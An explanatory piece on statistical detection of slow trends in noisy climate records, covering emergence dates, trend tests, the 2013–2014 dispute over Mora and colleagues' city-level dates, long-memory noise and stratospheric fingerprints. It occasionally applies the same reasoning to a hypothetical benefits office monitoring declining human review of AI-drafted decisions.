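### Two dates for London's warming

Li and colleagues used winter temperatures near London as an example. They took the warming trend and the noise from 30 runs of one climate model covering 1970 to 2015. The trend was 0.02°C a year, the noise was 0.6°C, and one winter's temperature was almost no help in predicting the next winter's.

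The noise is therefore 30 times the yearly trend, and the short formula gives 3.6 × 30^(2/3), or about 35 years. Li and colleagues report 41 years, and the difference is probably due to rounded inputs. They also report that the warming reaches twice the noise after 74 years, which implies that the noise was about 37 times the yearly trend before rounding. With that ratio, the short formula gives 40 years.

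They checked their method against the simulations by finding when at least 29 of the 30 runs showed warming and continued to do so. The resulting maps closely matched the ones from the formula. With a z of 2, London would show a warming trend by the detection time in about 97.5% of possible outcomes, but the trend would be statistically significant in only about half. Raising the chance of a significant trend to 90% lengthens the wait with the rounded inputs from 35 years to 49.

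With the same rounded inputs, S/N reaches 2 after 2 × 0.6 ÷ 0.02 = 60 years. By then, the average winter is warm enough that it would have been unusual in the old climate. A trend test has an even chance of showing that London's winters are warming earlier, after 35 years. At that point they have warmed by 0.7 K, only 1.2 times the noise, and about one winter in eight is still colder than the old average. Someone who wants evidence of a trend needs the detection time, but someone designing heating systems may care more about when S/N reaches 2.

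Researchers still use both approaches. *Score-based generative emulation of impact-relevant Earth system model outputs* (2025) used the signal-to-noise ratio to check how well a machine-learning system reproduced a climate model's results, but described Li and colleagues' method as more rigorous.

The trend test sometimes gives a later date than the S/N threshold. The time until S/N reaches 2 is proportional to σ/ω, while the detection time grows only with the 2/3 power of that ratio. With yearly readings and 50% power, the two dates coincide when the noise is about six times the yearly trend, after 12 years. With 90% power, they coincide after about 33 years. If S/N reaches 2 sooner than that, the record is still too short to estimate the slope reliably. The benefits office's five-year date is earlier than both crossover times, so a trend test would take longer unless the office also had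 a good record from before the decline.

### How much has changed by the time of detection

With a fixed signal-to-noise threshold, a quantity has always moved by the same amount when it emerges, however fast it was changing. This is not true of a trend test. The loss at detection is the yearly trend multiplied by the detection time:

ωn = [zσ × √(12/m) × √((1+φ)/(1−φ))]^(2/3) × ω^(1/3)

The loss by the time of detection therefore grows with the cube root of the trend. If a decline is eight times as fast, researchers detect it in a quarter of the time, but twice as much has been lost by then. The loss is smaller for a slower decline because researchers collect more readings before they detect it, and these average out more of the noise.

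The detection times below come from Weatherhead and colleagues and assume monthly noise of 10%, no autocorrelation and a 90% chance of detecting a real trend. Multiplying each detection time by the yearly decline gives the total loss by the time the trend is detected.

| Decline per year | Years to detect | Loss at detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 47.8 | 4.8% |
| 0.5% | 16.3 | 8.2% |
| 1% | 10.3 | 10.3% |
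| 2% | 6.5 | 13% |

A short detection time can therefore be falsely reassuring. Monitoring would reveal a fast decline within seven years, but only after a much larger loss than it would take to reveal a slow one. The slow decline has its own danger, since 48 years is long enough for people to stop keeping the record or forget why they started it.

The frequency of readings also affects how much a population changes before a trend is detected. Gerrodette calculated how long it would take to detect a 5% annual increase in otters, with two flights in each survey. Yearly surveys would take seven years, during which the population would grow by 41%. Surveys every three years would need half as many flights but take nine years, and the population would grow by 55%. Surveys every four years would take 12 years, and the population would grow by 80%. Gerrodette notes that for a species that is already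 rare, the total change before detection may matter more than the cost of the flights.

The formula for the loss relies on the noise staying the same while the trend continues. Li and colleagues list this as a condition of their method, along with a straight-line signal and noise that follows a bell curve. Some declines change the noise by making the measurements worse.

Taylor and Gerrodette simulated ship surveys of the vaquita, a small porpoise that lives only in Mexico's northern Gulf of California, and found that the count became less precise as the population shrank. The typical error was about 21% for a population of 1,000 but 39% for a population of 250. With 300 vaquitas and annual surveys for ten years, the slowest decline that the surveys could reliably detect was 18% a year, which would leave only 42 animals at the end. They concluded that if the authorities waited for a statistically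 significant decline before strengthening protection, the vaquita would probably die out first.

Taylor told Mongabay for *how acoustic monitoring gave us a last chance to save the vaquita* (2017) that underwater listening devices had later made it possible to prove the decline. The devices pick up the animals' sounds, so nobody has to see them.

### When the signal keeps doubling

All of these formulas assume a linear trend, but some changes grow by a constant percentage. If the whole quantity grows this way, as an otter population might, taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line and the usual formula applies. A small signal that keeps doubling on top of a stable background is harder to handle, because taking logarithms does not straighten the curve.

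Suppose the signal starts at s₀ and doubles every D years. With a threshold of k times the noise, it emerges after

D × log₂(kσ/s₀)

years, where log₂ counts the number of doublings needed. Halving σ removes exactly one doubling, so it brings emergence forward by D years and no more.

In a hypothetical nature reserve, a weed covers 0.1% of the ground and doubles its area every three years. The reserve's surveys have an error of 2 percentage points. If the threshold for emergence is twice the error, the weed emerges when it covers 4% of the ground, which takes 5.3 doublings, or 16 years. If better surveys halve the error, the weed emerges at 2%, after 13 years. If the weed instead spread steadily from nothing by 0.25 points a year, it would also reach 4% after 16 years, but halving the error would bring emergence forward by eight years.

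Even with a doubling curve fitted to the whole record, halving the error makes the weed's spread emerge only about one doubling time earlier. Six years before emergence, the weed covers only a quarter as much ground as it does at emergence, and before that even less. The early surveys therefore contain almost no information about its spread, and most of the evidence comes from the last few.

Misjudging the noise also shifts the date of emergence less than it would with a steady trend. If the surveys' error were three times as large as the staff believed, the doubling weed would emerge less than five years late. But by then it would cover 12% of the reserve instead of 4%, and if the staff needed another six years to bring it under control, it would spread to 48%.

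## Checking an estimated date for false confidence

The formulas for emergence and detection give a single year without indicating how reliable it is. In October 2013, *Nature* published emergence dates for individual cities that looked accurate to within a couple of years. Thirteen climate scientists later objected that the stated ranges were far too narrow. The resulting dispute shows several ways an estimate can look more certain than it is.

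### Dates for individual cities

In *The projected timing of climate departure from recent variability* (2013), Camilo Mora of the University of Hawaii and colleagues asked when each place would permanently leave its historical climate. They took one simulation from each of 39 climate models and found the hottest year at each place between 1860 and 2005. The emergence date was the year after which every year was hotter than that historical maximum. The average date across the models and the globe was 2069 with moderate emissions and 2047 with high emissions. For Lagos, they gave 2043, plus or minus two years.

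This definition is demanding because even the coolest future years must be hotter than the hottest past year. It gives later dates than a simple signal-to-noise ratio does. But a single unusual year can determine the result.

Hawkins, Anderson and colleagues, in *Uncertain timing of unprecedented climates* (2014), agreed that the climate signal would emerge first in the tropics, as earlier studies had found. They argued that Mora's dates were too precise everywhere and too early in some places.

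### When the simulation stops too soon

Mora's simulations ended in 2100, so "every later year" meant every year up to 2100. Hawkins illustrates the effect of this cutoff with one simulation of London in Climate Lab Book's *Uncertainties in the timing of unprecedented climates*. A cold spell around 2095 is the last before 2100 to fall below the historical maximum, so London emerges in 2096. But the same simulation continues to 2300 and has another unusually cold year in 2197, so with the longer record London emerges in 2198.

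Hawkins and colleagues call this "pseudo-emergence". A place that seems to emerge in 2096 has only a few years in which to fall back, so its emergence has hardly been tested. A reader of the blog pointed out that emergence can be permanent only if the yearly chance of falling back shrinks fast enough. If warming levels off and that chance stays at 1%, the place has a 37% chance of staying emerged for a century and a 13% chance of staying emerged for two.

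Mora's team also assigned the year 2100 to places that had not emerged by then, which makes the average date earlier. If three simulations of a place emerge in 2060, 2080 and 2180, the average is 2107, but replacing the last date with 2100 lowers it to 2080. Rainfall varies so much that it rarely emerges under this definition, so the method gave it a date of exactly 2100, with no uncertainty, almost everywhere.

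Hawkins and colleagues repeated the temperature analysis with 13 models that ran to 2300. In the median model, 41% of the dates up to 2100, weighted by area, were unreliable. Pseudo-emergence accounted for 31%, and the other 10% came from places that were simply assigned the year 2100. Some emergence dated as early as 2050 turned out to be temporary. No model showed permanent emergence everywhere even by 2250.

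The simplest check is to change where the record ends. Researchers who cannot extend a simulation can still cut it short, for example at 2080, and see which estimated dates change. If the trend in a place has not emerged by the end of the simulation, its date should be recorded as "after 2100" or "not yet". The same applies to a short record of human oversight. If a benefits office's review rate has been below its old minimum for only the last two years, any claim that the change is permanent is based on just two readings.

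### One world and many simulations

Mora and colleagues used the standard error of the mean as their measure of uncertainty. This is the standard deviation of the dates, σ, divided by the square root of the number of simulations:

standard error = σ ÷ √39 ≈ 0.16σ

The stated range describes how precisely 39 simulations estimate their average. But the real climate will follow one path, with its own El Niños and cold spells, and that path can fall anywhere within the simulations' spread. If the dates follow a bell curve, only about 13% lie within 0.16 standard deviations of the mean. Hawkins and colleagues therefore estimated a more than 85% chance that a place would emerge outside its stated range.

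For Lagos, multiplying the two-year margin by √39 gives about 12 years either side, or a window of about 25 years. Pidcock (2014), in *Overconfident predictions risk damaging trust in climate science, prominent scientists warn*, reports that Hawkins and colleagues gave a likely range of 2024 to 2052, or 28 years. The middle of that range is five years from Mora's date, but a city planner would treat the two forecasts very differently.

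Part of this spread would remain even with a perfect model. Hawkins and colleagues examined 30 runs of one model that differed only in their natural fluctuations. The estimated date of emergence for Lagos was as early as 2007 in one run and as late as 2039 in another. Across three-quarters of the planet, the middle 68% of emergence dates spanned more than 20 years, but the standard error was below six years everywhere.

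Hawkins and Sutton smoothed the signal, so no single cold year could move a date very far, and their dates varied much less between runs of one model than Mora's did. Much of the extra spread in Mora's dates therefore probably comes from how Mora defined them.

A useful test of any stated range is to ask how more simulations would change it. Four times as many would halve the standard error, and an infinite number would reduce it to zero, without any change in the real climate. Similarly, if fifty benefits offices have emergence dates with a standard deviation of five years, the standard error of their average date is about 0.7 years, but nearly nine in ten of the offices would emerge more than 0.7 years before or after that average.

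### What Mora and colleagues conceded

*Nature* published *Mora et al. reply* alongside the criticism. In it, Mora, Frazier, Longman and their co-authors (2014) maintained that their findings were conservative and "remain unaltered". Hawkins quoted the reply at length on Climate Lab Book and answered it line by line.

Mora and colleagues conceded that stopping in 2100 was "a valid constraint" and accepted that a date of 2100 in their results meant 2100 or later, or possibly never. They also described places as departing from their old climate "for the remainder of the twenty-first century", which is a weaker claim than departing permanently.

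They disputed how much this mattered. When they used the median of the models, which depends less on very late dates, the global date moved from 2069 to 2076 with moderate emissions and from 2047 to 2045 with high emissions. They added that in 7 of the 13 longer simulations, the global median date was similar to their original result or earlier. Hawkins answered that the other six gave substantially later dates. In one, the date moved from about 2080 to about 2250.

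They continued to defend their use of the standard error, arguing that they had labelled it clearly and that anyone who preferred the standard deviation could multiply by √39. They also argued that the average of many models matches the observed climate better than most individual models do, so uncertainty around that average was the right kind to report. They cited a 2007 paper by Claudia Tebaldi and Reto Knutti in support. Tebaldi told Pidcock that they had taken the work "absurdly out of context", and wrote to *Nature* that the paper presented arguments against their approach.

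Hawkins gave two further reasons to doubt the argument. A model can reproduce today's average climate and still get the rate of future warming wrong, because that rate depends on feedbacks, such as changes in clouds, that today's averages hardly test. Many models also share components. One study had suggested that there were effectively only about eight independent models, and using 8 instead of 39 in the formula would more than double the standard error.

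*Nature* also asked Scott Power of the Australian Bureau of Meteorology, who had worked on neither paper, to assess the dispute. Power (2014), in *Climate science*, concluded that the departure from past climates could begin "sooner or much later" than Mora's team had estimated. Power considered the critics' range more realistic but thought that important conclusions of the original paper still held. That assessment seems fair, since the recalculated medians offer some support for the global dates but nothing in the reply justifies a range of two years for a city.

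### Errors in the measurements

So far the dates have come from simulations, where the temperature is known exactly. Real records contain errors because weather stations move, some regions have few thermometers, and the groups that compile global temperatures have to fill the gaps with statistical estimates. The groups that produce the GISTEMP and HadCRUT5 datasets each publish 200 equally likely versions of their temperature record, which differ within the known errors.

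In their study of observed warming, Shaw and Lenssen used these versions to find out how much measurement error delays detection. For each region they fitted a straight line to the first three years of usable data, then to the first four, and so on. They counted a trend as having emerged once its slope rose above the 95% range of chance slopes from a control run and stayed above it for the rest of the record.

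They calculated a "median" date and a "strict" date. The median date uses the middle slope of the 200 versions and is close to what a researcher would get from a single dataset. The strict date is when 95% of the versions have emerged. To include uncertainty about the noise, they repeated the work with control runs from four models that reproduced regional variability well. With 200 versions of each of two datasets, this gives 1,600 estimates for each region.

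Their finding that warming had emerged over more than half of the world's land by 2000 is already based on the strict date, and by 2020 the share was over 90%. Antarctica, which has too little data, was the only place where warming had not emerged. But the strict date was more than ten years later than the median date over 75% of the land, and more than 20 years later over 35%.

Errors in the observations caused more of this delay than differences between the models. With one dataset and one model, there was no delay in West and Central Europe, which has good records and fairly steady warming. Five other regions had delays of 17 to 65 years, and in each, warming slowed or reversed soon after the median date. The middle version stayed above the threshold, but versions with slightly less warming took decades longer to emerge. In eastern North America, a slow natural swing had made the trend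 look established too early, and the stricter rule prevented this false alarm.

The longest delays were mostly in the Global South. Warming on the Brazilian coast had emerged by 1950 even on the strict definition, but in parts of the nearby Amazon it emerged decades later. In South-East Asia and north-western South America, the observations have become less certain in recent decades. A late date can therefore result from poor measurements rather than slow change. Similarly, if two government agencies reduce their checks on AI equally fast but only one keeps good records, the decline could be detected later at the other.

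Shaw and Lenssen's dates still depend on where the record ends, since "the rest of the record" runs only to the present. This risk is smaller than in Mora's study, because one cold year has little effect on a slope fitted to a century of data.

### Slow swings that look like trends

All of these tests assume that researchers know how the climate varies without human influence. Timothy Cohn and Harry Lins of the US Geological Survey questioned that assumption in *Nature's style* (2005). The Survey's long river records show wet and dry periods that last for decades.

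The detection formula allows for autocorrelation but assumes that it fades quickly. If neighbouring years have a correlation of 0.54, years a decade apart have a correlation of only 0.002. In a record with long memory, neighbouring years may have the same correlation of 0.54, but it is still about 0.27 after ten years and 0.14 after a hundred. Such a record can stay above or below its mean for decades without any outside cause. Doubling its length also helps less, cutting the error in the slope by a factor of about 2.2, compared with 2.8 when memory is short.

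Cohn and Lins simulated records of this kind with no trend and applied tests that are supposed to give a false alarm 5% of the time. With about as much long memory as in this example, a test that treated the readings as independent found a significant trend about half the time. A test that allowed only for short memory did better, but with slightly stronger long memory its false-alarm rate was still about 25%. Longer records made little difference. Cohn and Lins designed a test whose false-alarm rate stayed close to 5%, and when there was no long memory, it found real trends almost as well as the ordinary test.

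They then tested the warming of the northern hemisphere from 1856 to 2002. Every method gave a trend of about 0.005°C a year, but the chance that noise alone would produce such a trend depended enormously on the type of noise they assumed.

| Assumed noise | Chance of a trend this large |
|---|---|
| Independent years | About 2 in a billion billion billion |
| Short memory | About 5 in 100 billion |
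| Long memory | 0.5% to 0.9% |
| Long and short memory together | About 7% |

The last result is not significant by the usual 5% standard. Cohn and Lins did not doubt that the planet had warmed, but they thought natural dynamics might explain the warming. The hydrologist Demetris Koutsoyiannis defended their work online in *Two comments on “Naturally trendy?” by Rasmus E. Benestad on Real Climate* (2005), where he argued that the standard statistics of climate science were incorrect.

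### How physics narrows the choice

The climate scientist Rasmus Benestad, posting on the blog RealClimate as rasmus (2005), had argued in *Naturally trendy?*, a reply to Cohn and Lins, that their test was probably circular because they had estimated the climate's memory from the same temperatures whose trend they wanted to test. A century of greenhouse warming makes each decade resemble the one before it, so part of the signal ends up in the estimate of the noise. Control runs avoid this problem because they contain no human influence. Benestad also reported that no climate model produced a rise like the observed one without extra greenhouse gases.

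He also pointed out that the planet's temperature cannot drift freely, because warming takes energy. A statistical model of the noise does not include this limit. If the surface had warmed by drawing heat from the ocean, for example, the ocean should have cooled, but measurements show that it gained heat in the second half of the twentieth century.

Control runs are also imperfect, because climate models may not capture all of the slowest natural swings, especially those lasting more than a century. Imbers, Lopez and colleagues (2014), in *Sensitivity of climate change detection and attribution to the characterization of internal climate variability*, therefore tested the warming without using control runs to represent the noise. They used a simple physical model to calculate the temperature pattern that greenhouse gases, other pollution, volcanoes and the sun should each have produced over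 time. They then simultaneously estimated the leftover noise and how much of each pattern was present in the observed global temperature. The greenhouse signal remained significant whether the noise was assumed to have short or long memory.

An earlier study by the same team, *Testing the robustness of the anthropogenic climate change detection statements using different empirical models* (Imbers, Lopez and colleagues, 2013), did the same with patterns from four published analyses. In three of the four, the leftover noise had about as much long memory as in the example above, or more. Long memory generally widened the uncertainty, but the human contribution stayed clearly above zero in every case. It also did so after the study added natural cycles of 20 and 60 years, which two other researchers had proposed to explain recent warming. The test is not fully independent, because the four analyses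 had already fitted their patterns to observed temperatures.

Cohn and Lins fitted only a straight line, so their method treats dips after volcanic eruptions and changes in the pace of warming as noise, which can look like slow natural swings. This may explain much of the difference between their result and that of Imbers and colleagues. The choice of statistical model still matters, as *Summary of the Climate Dialogue on Long-Term Persistence* (Crok, Strengers and colleagues, 2014) emphasises in its account of a later debate between Benestad, Koutsoyiannis and Armin Bunde. Physics rules out many of the alternative models for global temperature, but Imbers and colleagues caution that other climate variables and smaller regions need more extensive tests.

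The long-memory objection is harder to answer for human oversight. New managers, budget cycles and changes of government can push an office's review rate up or down for years, and no law of physics limits how far it drifts. If monthly review rates had as much long memory as Cohn and Lins simulated, an ordinary trend test on about eight years of data would find a significant trend roughly half the time, even with no lasting decline. Eight years is also too short to measure long memory reliably. Researchers could calculate the detection date once assuming short memory and once assuming long memory, then publish both dates to show how much the result depends on that assumption.

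## Detecting the same change earlier

Researchers can sometimes detect the same change earlier by measuring where conditions fluctuate least, subtracting fluctuations whose causes they understand, or combining several measurements. Each method requires them to know something about the system before the trend is visible. If they are wrong about the system, they may miss a real trend or find a false one.

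### Looking where little else changes

In 1967 the climate scientists Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald used a simple model to predict that extra carbon dioxide would warm the troposphere, roughly the lowest 15 km of the atmosphere, and cool the stratosphere above it. The warming has had most of the attention because people live in the troposphere. But the cooling is easier to detect in the upper stratosphere, where temperatures vary little from natural causes.

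Santer, Solomon and colleagues (2025), in *Human influence on climate detectable in the late 19th century*, asked when scientists could first have detected a human influence on climate with high confidence if they had had today's instruments and climate models in 1860. Those scientists could have detected it in about 1885, from cooling in the middle and upper stratosphere. With good measurements only for the middle latitudes of the northern hemisphere, they would have needed until 1894.

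According to Scientific American's *A Thought Experiment Reveals the Fingerprints of Climate Change Came Early*, besides accurate monitoring from 1860, the researchers assumed that the inputs to their nine climate models were reliable, including past greenhouse gases, pollution, volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun. They also assumed that the models responded realistically and had about the right amount of natural variability. They compared the models with observations and found no errors large enough to overturn the result.

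Carbon dioxide rose by only 10 parts per million between 1860 and 1899, compared with about 54 between 2000 and 2024. The earlier rise was still enough to produce a detectable signal in the stratosphere. In the troposphere, the signal emerged only in the second half of the twentieth century, partly because natural temperature patterns there are more similar to the human-caused pattern. The detection dates for the two layers were therefore at least 65 years apart, even though the gases and models were the same.

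In *Counterfactual history*, the historian James Rodger Fleming (2025) rejects the whole exercise. He points out that nineteenth-century scientists lacked detailed measurements and a proper understanding of radiant heat, and compares the study to imagining the Confederacy with modern weapons. This is a fair warning against treating 1885 as a missed opportunity. Even with the instruments, nobody would have had a reason to look for cooling at an altitude of 40 km before Manabe and Wetherald predicted it 82 years later. The date is still useful because it implies that natural variability alone would have hidden the change for about 25 years, and that any further delay had other causes.

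### Where ozone loss first stood out

Some of the same researchers asked a similar question about the ozone layer in *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s* (Guan, Santer and colleagues, 2026). They imagined that satellites as good as today's had measured ozone at every height since 1950, and used 16 runs of a single model of the climate and its chemistry. For each place and height, the signal was the average ozone trend since 1950 across the runs, and the noise was the standard deviation of the runs' trends around that average. They dated the loss's emergence to the first year from which the signal stayed at least 1.96 times the noise until 2000.

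The earliest date was 1957, in the upper stratosphere over the tropics. Ozone losses were larger nearer the poles, but ozone varied least around 20 degrees north and south. The main cause was carbon tetrachloride, which industry had used as a solvent for decades. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the spray-can and refrigerator gases usually blamed for ozone loss, were still scarce.

Measuring total ozone overhead would not have revealed the loss so early, because changes at different heights can mask one another in the total. During the 1950s, the noise in the total was also at least twice as large as the loss at every latitude. Guan and colleagues' dates for the global layers also differ, with 1959 for the upper stratosphere, 1968 for the middle and 1976 for the lower.

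The 1957 date should not be taken too literally. A single record would have had only about an even chance of showing a significant trend by then, and the chance would not have reached 90% until about 1960. Also, nobody in 1957 could have known that the signal would stay above the threshold until 2000.

The noise estimate also comes mostly from one model. In the upper stratosphere, the model's year-to-year variability closely matched satellite measurements from 2005 to 2014, but that record is too short to check the variability of longer trends. Guan and colleagues found similar patterns of signal and noise for 1965–1979 in 19 runs from nine other models. This agreement makes the early emergence in the upper stratosphere more credible than the exact year.

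Ozone recovery can also be detected earlier where the noise is low. In the simulations, the rise in upper stratospheric ozone between 2000 and 2014 was 18 times the noise. In the lower stratosphere, neither the simulations nor the satellite data showed a significant global recovery. *Projected rapid response of stratospheric temperature to stringent climate mitigation* applies similar reasoning to cuts in greenhouse gas emissions, whose first effects may be hard to see in surface temperatures.

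### Years lost to noise and years lost to not measuring

These thought experiments make it possible to split the delay before a detection into two parts:

total delay = (earliest possible detection − start of monitoring in the thought experiment) + (actual detection − earliest possible detection)

The first part is how long noise would hide the change even if the measurements were perfect. The second is the delay caused by missing or poor measurements, or by nobody analysing the data.

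| Change | Imagined start of monitoring | Earliest possible detection | What actually happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling of the middle and upper stratosphere | 1860 | About 1885 | Satellite monitoring began in the late 1970s |
| Ozone loss in the tropical upper stratosphere | 1950 | 1957 | Scientists reported upper stratospheric losses in the late 1980s |
| Ozone loss in the Antarctic lower stratosphere | 1950 | 1976 | Scientists reported the ozone hole in 1985 |

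In the tropical upper stratosphere, noise accounts for about seven years of the delay and the lack of adequate measurements for about thirty. Over Antarctica, noise accounts for most of the delay. The loss was too small to distinguish from noise for 26 years, and nobody reported it for another nine. The Antarctic comparison is rough, because the 1985 report was about total ozone and the 1976 date is for one layer. Some governments had already acted on a chemical prediction from 1974, and CFC spray cans were disappearing by 1980.

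Better statistics can shorten only the first part of the delay, because they cannot replace measurements that nobody took. Scientists have reconstructed past levels of carbon tetrachloride from air trapped in old Antarctic snow, but no such archive exists for the ozone above the tropics in 1957.

Existing measurements can also go unused. Satellite data on temperatures at altitudes of 25 to 50 km go back to at least 1986. *Exceptional stratospheric contribution to human fingerprints on atmospheric temperature* (Santer, Po-Chedley and colleagues, 2023) describes itself as the first study to include that layer when looking for the pattern of human influence on the climate.

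An organisation that wants to detect a loss of human oversight faces the same two delays. In the benefits office, the decline in the overall review rate took five years to emerge, by which time the rate had fallen 10 points. Suppose that the rate for first-time disability claims, which almost always get a full review, varies by 1 point and falls by 0.5 points a year. That decline would emerge after four years and a fall of 2 points. But the office would see it only if it kept separate records for those claims, and it would need some reason to expect AI to affect them too.

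### Subtracting known causes of noise

Guan and colleagues had one more advantage over a real observer in 1957. Before looking for a trend, they subtracted the effect of the sun's roughly 11-year cycle of brightening and dimming, which raises and lowers ozone. When they left this effect in, the earliest emergence moved from 1957 to 1963.

How much time this saves depends on how much of the noise has a known cause. If known causes explain a fraction R² of the variance (the square of the standard deviation), subtracting them leaves

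remaining noise = original noise × √(1 − R²)

If they explain three-quarters of the variance, the noise halves, and so does the time a steady trend takes to reach a given signal-to-noise ratio. If they explain a quarter, the noise falls by only 13%.

A recent dispute over whether global warming has sped up shows how much can depend on this step. In *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet* (2024), Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues analysed four records of global temperature up to 2023. They fitted straight lines that could change slope in any year, allowed for autocorrelation, and penalised each extra break to avoid fitting short-term fluctuations. All four records showed a faster rise beginning in the 1960s or early 1970s, but none showed a later change.

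In the HadCRUT5 record, the most likely date for a later break was 2012. The warming rate was 0.019°C a year before the break and 0.029°C a year after it, an increase of 53%. But with only eleven years of data after the break, the difference between the two rates was just 1.5 times its standard error.

The test required a ratio of 3.1 instead of the usual 2 because Beaulieu and colleagues had searched many possible years for the largest change. Even a record with no change in its trend will usually have some year that looks like a turning point. They simulated 100,000 such records and set the threshold so that only 5% would give a false alarm. To meet that threshold, the warming rate after 2012 had to be 107% higher than before. If they had had an independent reason to test 2012, they could have used the usual threshold, and by the same arithmetic an increase of about 70% would have been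 enough.

Across the four datasets, the rate would have needed to rise by at least 55% for the change to be detectable in 2024. Smaller increases become detectable with more years of data, so for a break in 2012, an increase of about 40% would be detectable by 2040. Beaulieu and colleagues stressed that an acceleration too small to detect yet might already have happened, and mentioned that including El Niño in the model could reveal a change sooner.

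### The acceleration after El Niño is removed

Foster and Rahmstorf (2026), in *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly*, followed that suggestion. They estimated how much of each month's global temperature came from three natural causes. These were volcanic particles, which cool the planet, changes in the sun, and El Niño, a recurring warming of the tropical Pacific that raises temperatures around the world. Their model was

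temperature = smooth trend + volcanoes + El Niño + sun + remaining noise

Each cause has its own record, so the researchers could estimate the size of its effect and how many months later it appeared. They first fitted a smooth curve to the temperatures and then matched the fluctuations around it to the three records. After subtracting the estimated effects, they fitted a new curve to the adjusted temperatures and repeated the process until the results barely changed.

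They then tested five temperature datasets for a change since 1970, using the same kind of break test as Beaulieu and colleagues and a second test that fitted a steadily bending curve. Without the adjustment, neither test detected a change in any dataset at the 95% confidence level. With it, both tests detected a change in all five, the curve test with more than 98% confidence and the break test with more than 99%. The break came in 2013 or early 2014. Warming was about 0.2°C a decade before the break, and the estimates for the years since then ranged from 0.34 to 0.42°C a decade.

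The main objection is that the adjusted temperatures are estimates. Lenssen (2026), in *How robust is our accelerometer?*, considers the methods generally sound but notes that the tests do not include the uncertainty in the adjustment. The statistician Robert Lund, who worked on the 2024 study, made the same criticism in Live Science's *'The warming trend nearly doubled after 2014'* and said there was still no statistical evidence of a sudden acceleration.

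The uncertainty matters most near the end of the record. If El Niño warmed 2024 by 0.15°C but the adjustment removed only 0.10°C, the remaining 0.05°C would look like part of the trend. Because it falls in the last year, it would tilt the final section of the line more than the same error in the middle would. Foster and Rahmstorf acknowledge that they may not have removed all of El Niño's effect on 2023 and 2024. When they left out those two years, the break remained significant at the 95% level in only two of the five datasets.

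They also report that in 2022 the climate scientist Mark Richardson found a significant acceleration in four of five similarly adjusted datasets, but argued from climate simulations that the standard error ranges were too narrow. Richardson expected robust detection to be possible only from around 2026.

Other scientists disagree about how large the acceleration is, or whether there has been one. In *Pace of global warming has nearly doubled since 2015, reveals study* (2026), Tandon quotes the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather, who calls removing El Niño "more of an art than a science" and doubts that the rate can be determined to be 0.35°C a decade rather than another assessment's 0.27°C. The climate scientist Michael Mann sees no acceleration over the past decade and attributes the recent heat spikes to El Niño. Beaulieu found it reassuring that all five datasets agree, but cautioned that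 the acceleration might be temporary. All five also received the same adjustment, and any error in it could affect them all, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Some acceleration is still likely. Countries have cut the sulphur pollution that used to mask part of the warming, and the energy imbalance that drives warming has grown. In the climate models that Lenssen examined, the average warming rate rose from 0.18°C a decade in 2000–2012 to 0.30°C in 2013–2025, although the rates in individual runs overlapped widely. But the 98% figure holds only if the subtraction is accurate. Foster and Rahmstorf could test how much errors in it matter by producing many plausible versions of the adjusted record and counting how many still show a significant change, much as Shaw and Lenssen did with errors in temperature measurements.

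To subtract a source of noise, researchers need a separate record of it and a good estimate of its effect. They also need to know that the change they are looking for does not affect the source. In the benefits office, caseworkers may review fewer decisions when the caseload is heavy. The office could estimate this effect from the years before it introduced AI and subtract it from later figures. But if the office now accepts more claims because AI has made drafting faster, part of the heavier caseload is an effect of AI, and subtracting the full caseload effect would hide some of the decline.

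### Adding up several weak signals

Combining measurements can reveal a change earlier than any one of them would alone. Suppose the benefits office tracks the share of decisions that caseworkers fully review and the minutes they spend on each review. Both are falling, and either decline would take five years to emerge on its own. The office could instead divide each fall by that measure's usual standard deviation and average the two results. The signal stays the same size, but the noise shrinks by a factor of √2 if the two measures fluctuate independently, so the decline emerges after about three and a half years.

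Adding measures does not always help. If the office includes a third measure that AI has not affected, the average signal falls by a third, and emergence takes about 4.3 years. If two measures always rise and fall together, averaging them does not make the change detectable any earlier.

King, Harrington and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of multivariate climate change signals*, combined observed temperature with rainfall. For each place they had eight yearly series, one for temperature and one for rainfall in each season. They expressed every value relative to the mean and standard deviation for 1901–1930, then allowed for the tendency of some series to move together, so that a hot, dry summer would not count as two separate surprises. The result was a single number for each year:

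distance = √(sum of squared departures)

where each departure is measured in standard deviations along one of eight uncorrelated combinations of the original series. King and colleagues converted the distance to a common scale, because eight series will produce a larger total than four even when nothing has changed. A place emerged when the 11-year average passed a level equivalent to two standard deviations and stayed above it.

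Changes in rainfall alone emerged almost nowhere, but combining rainfall with temperature brought emergence forward by two to three decades in some areas. King and colleagues explain that even small changes in one variable increase the overall departure from the old climate. Temperature still accounted for most of the change, and change still emerged first in the tropics.

Part of the gain may come from the method, however, because 30 years is a short period for estimating how eight series normally vary together. If the years are independent and follow a bell curve, the average squared distance in later years is about 50% too large, even in a climate that has not changed. The excess is about 25% with the four series in the temperature-only analysis, so the combined measure starts closer to the threshold. King and colleagues found little difference when they used 1911–1940 as the baseline,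 but that period is also only 30 years long.

The distance also doesn't show the direction of change. A place that became cooler and wetter would score as highly as one that became hotter and drier by the same amount, so the measure can show that the climate is unusual but not whether people changed it. King and colleagues did not separate human causes from natural ones, although they think human influence probably dominates over such a long period.

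### Searching for a predicted pattern

Santer's studies of the stratosphere also combine many measurements, but they look for one particular pattern of change, known as a fingerprint. Santer (2026), in *New Developments in “Fingerprint” Studies with Atmospheric Temperature*, sets out the steps:

1. Climate models supply the pattern of temperature change that human activity should produce at each latitude and height.
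2. The researchers compare each year's satellite measurements with the pattern and give the year a similarity score. If the influence is real, the scores should rise over time.
3. They score every year of a control run in the same way, which shows how large a rise natural variability can produce.
4. They divide the observed trend in the scores by the standard deviation of control-run trends of the same length.

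A simplified example with two layers of air shows why this reduces noise. Suppose human activity warms the lower layer by 0.3°C and cools the upper one by 0.3°C, while a natural swing warms both by 0.5°C. The lower layer warms by 0.8°C in total, most of it natural. If the score is the lower layer's temperature change minus the upper layer's, the natural swing cancels out, leaving 0.6°C, all of it from human activity.

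In the real atmosphere, natural variability comes close to canceling out between 25 and 50 km. Human influence cools that layer at every latitude, while natural fluctuations tend to warm some parts and cool others. The layer also cooled by 1 to 2°C between 1986 and 2022, which is large relative to its natural variability. Santer and colleagues found in 2023 that analyzing this layer along with the lower ones raised the signal-to-noise ratio fivefold. For a steady trend, that would cut the detection time by about two-thirds.

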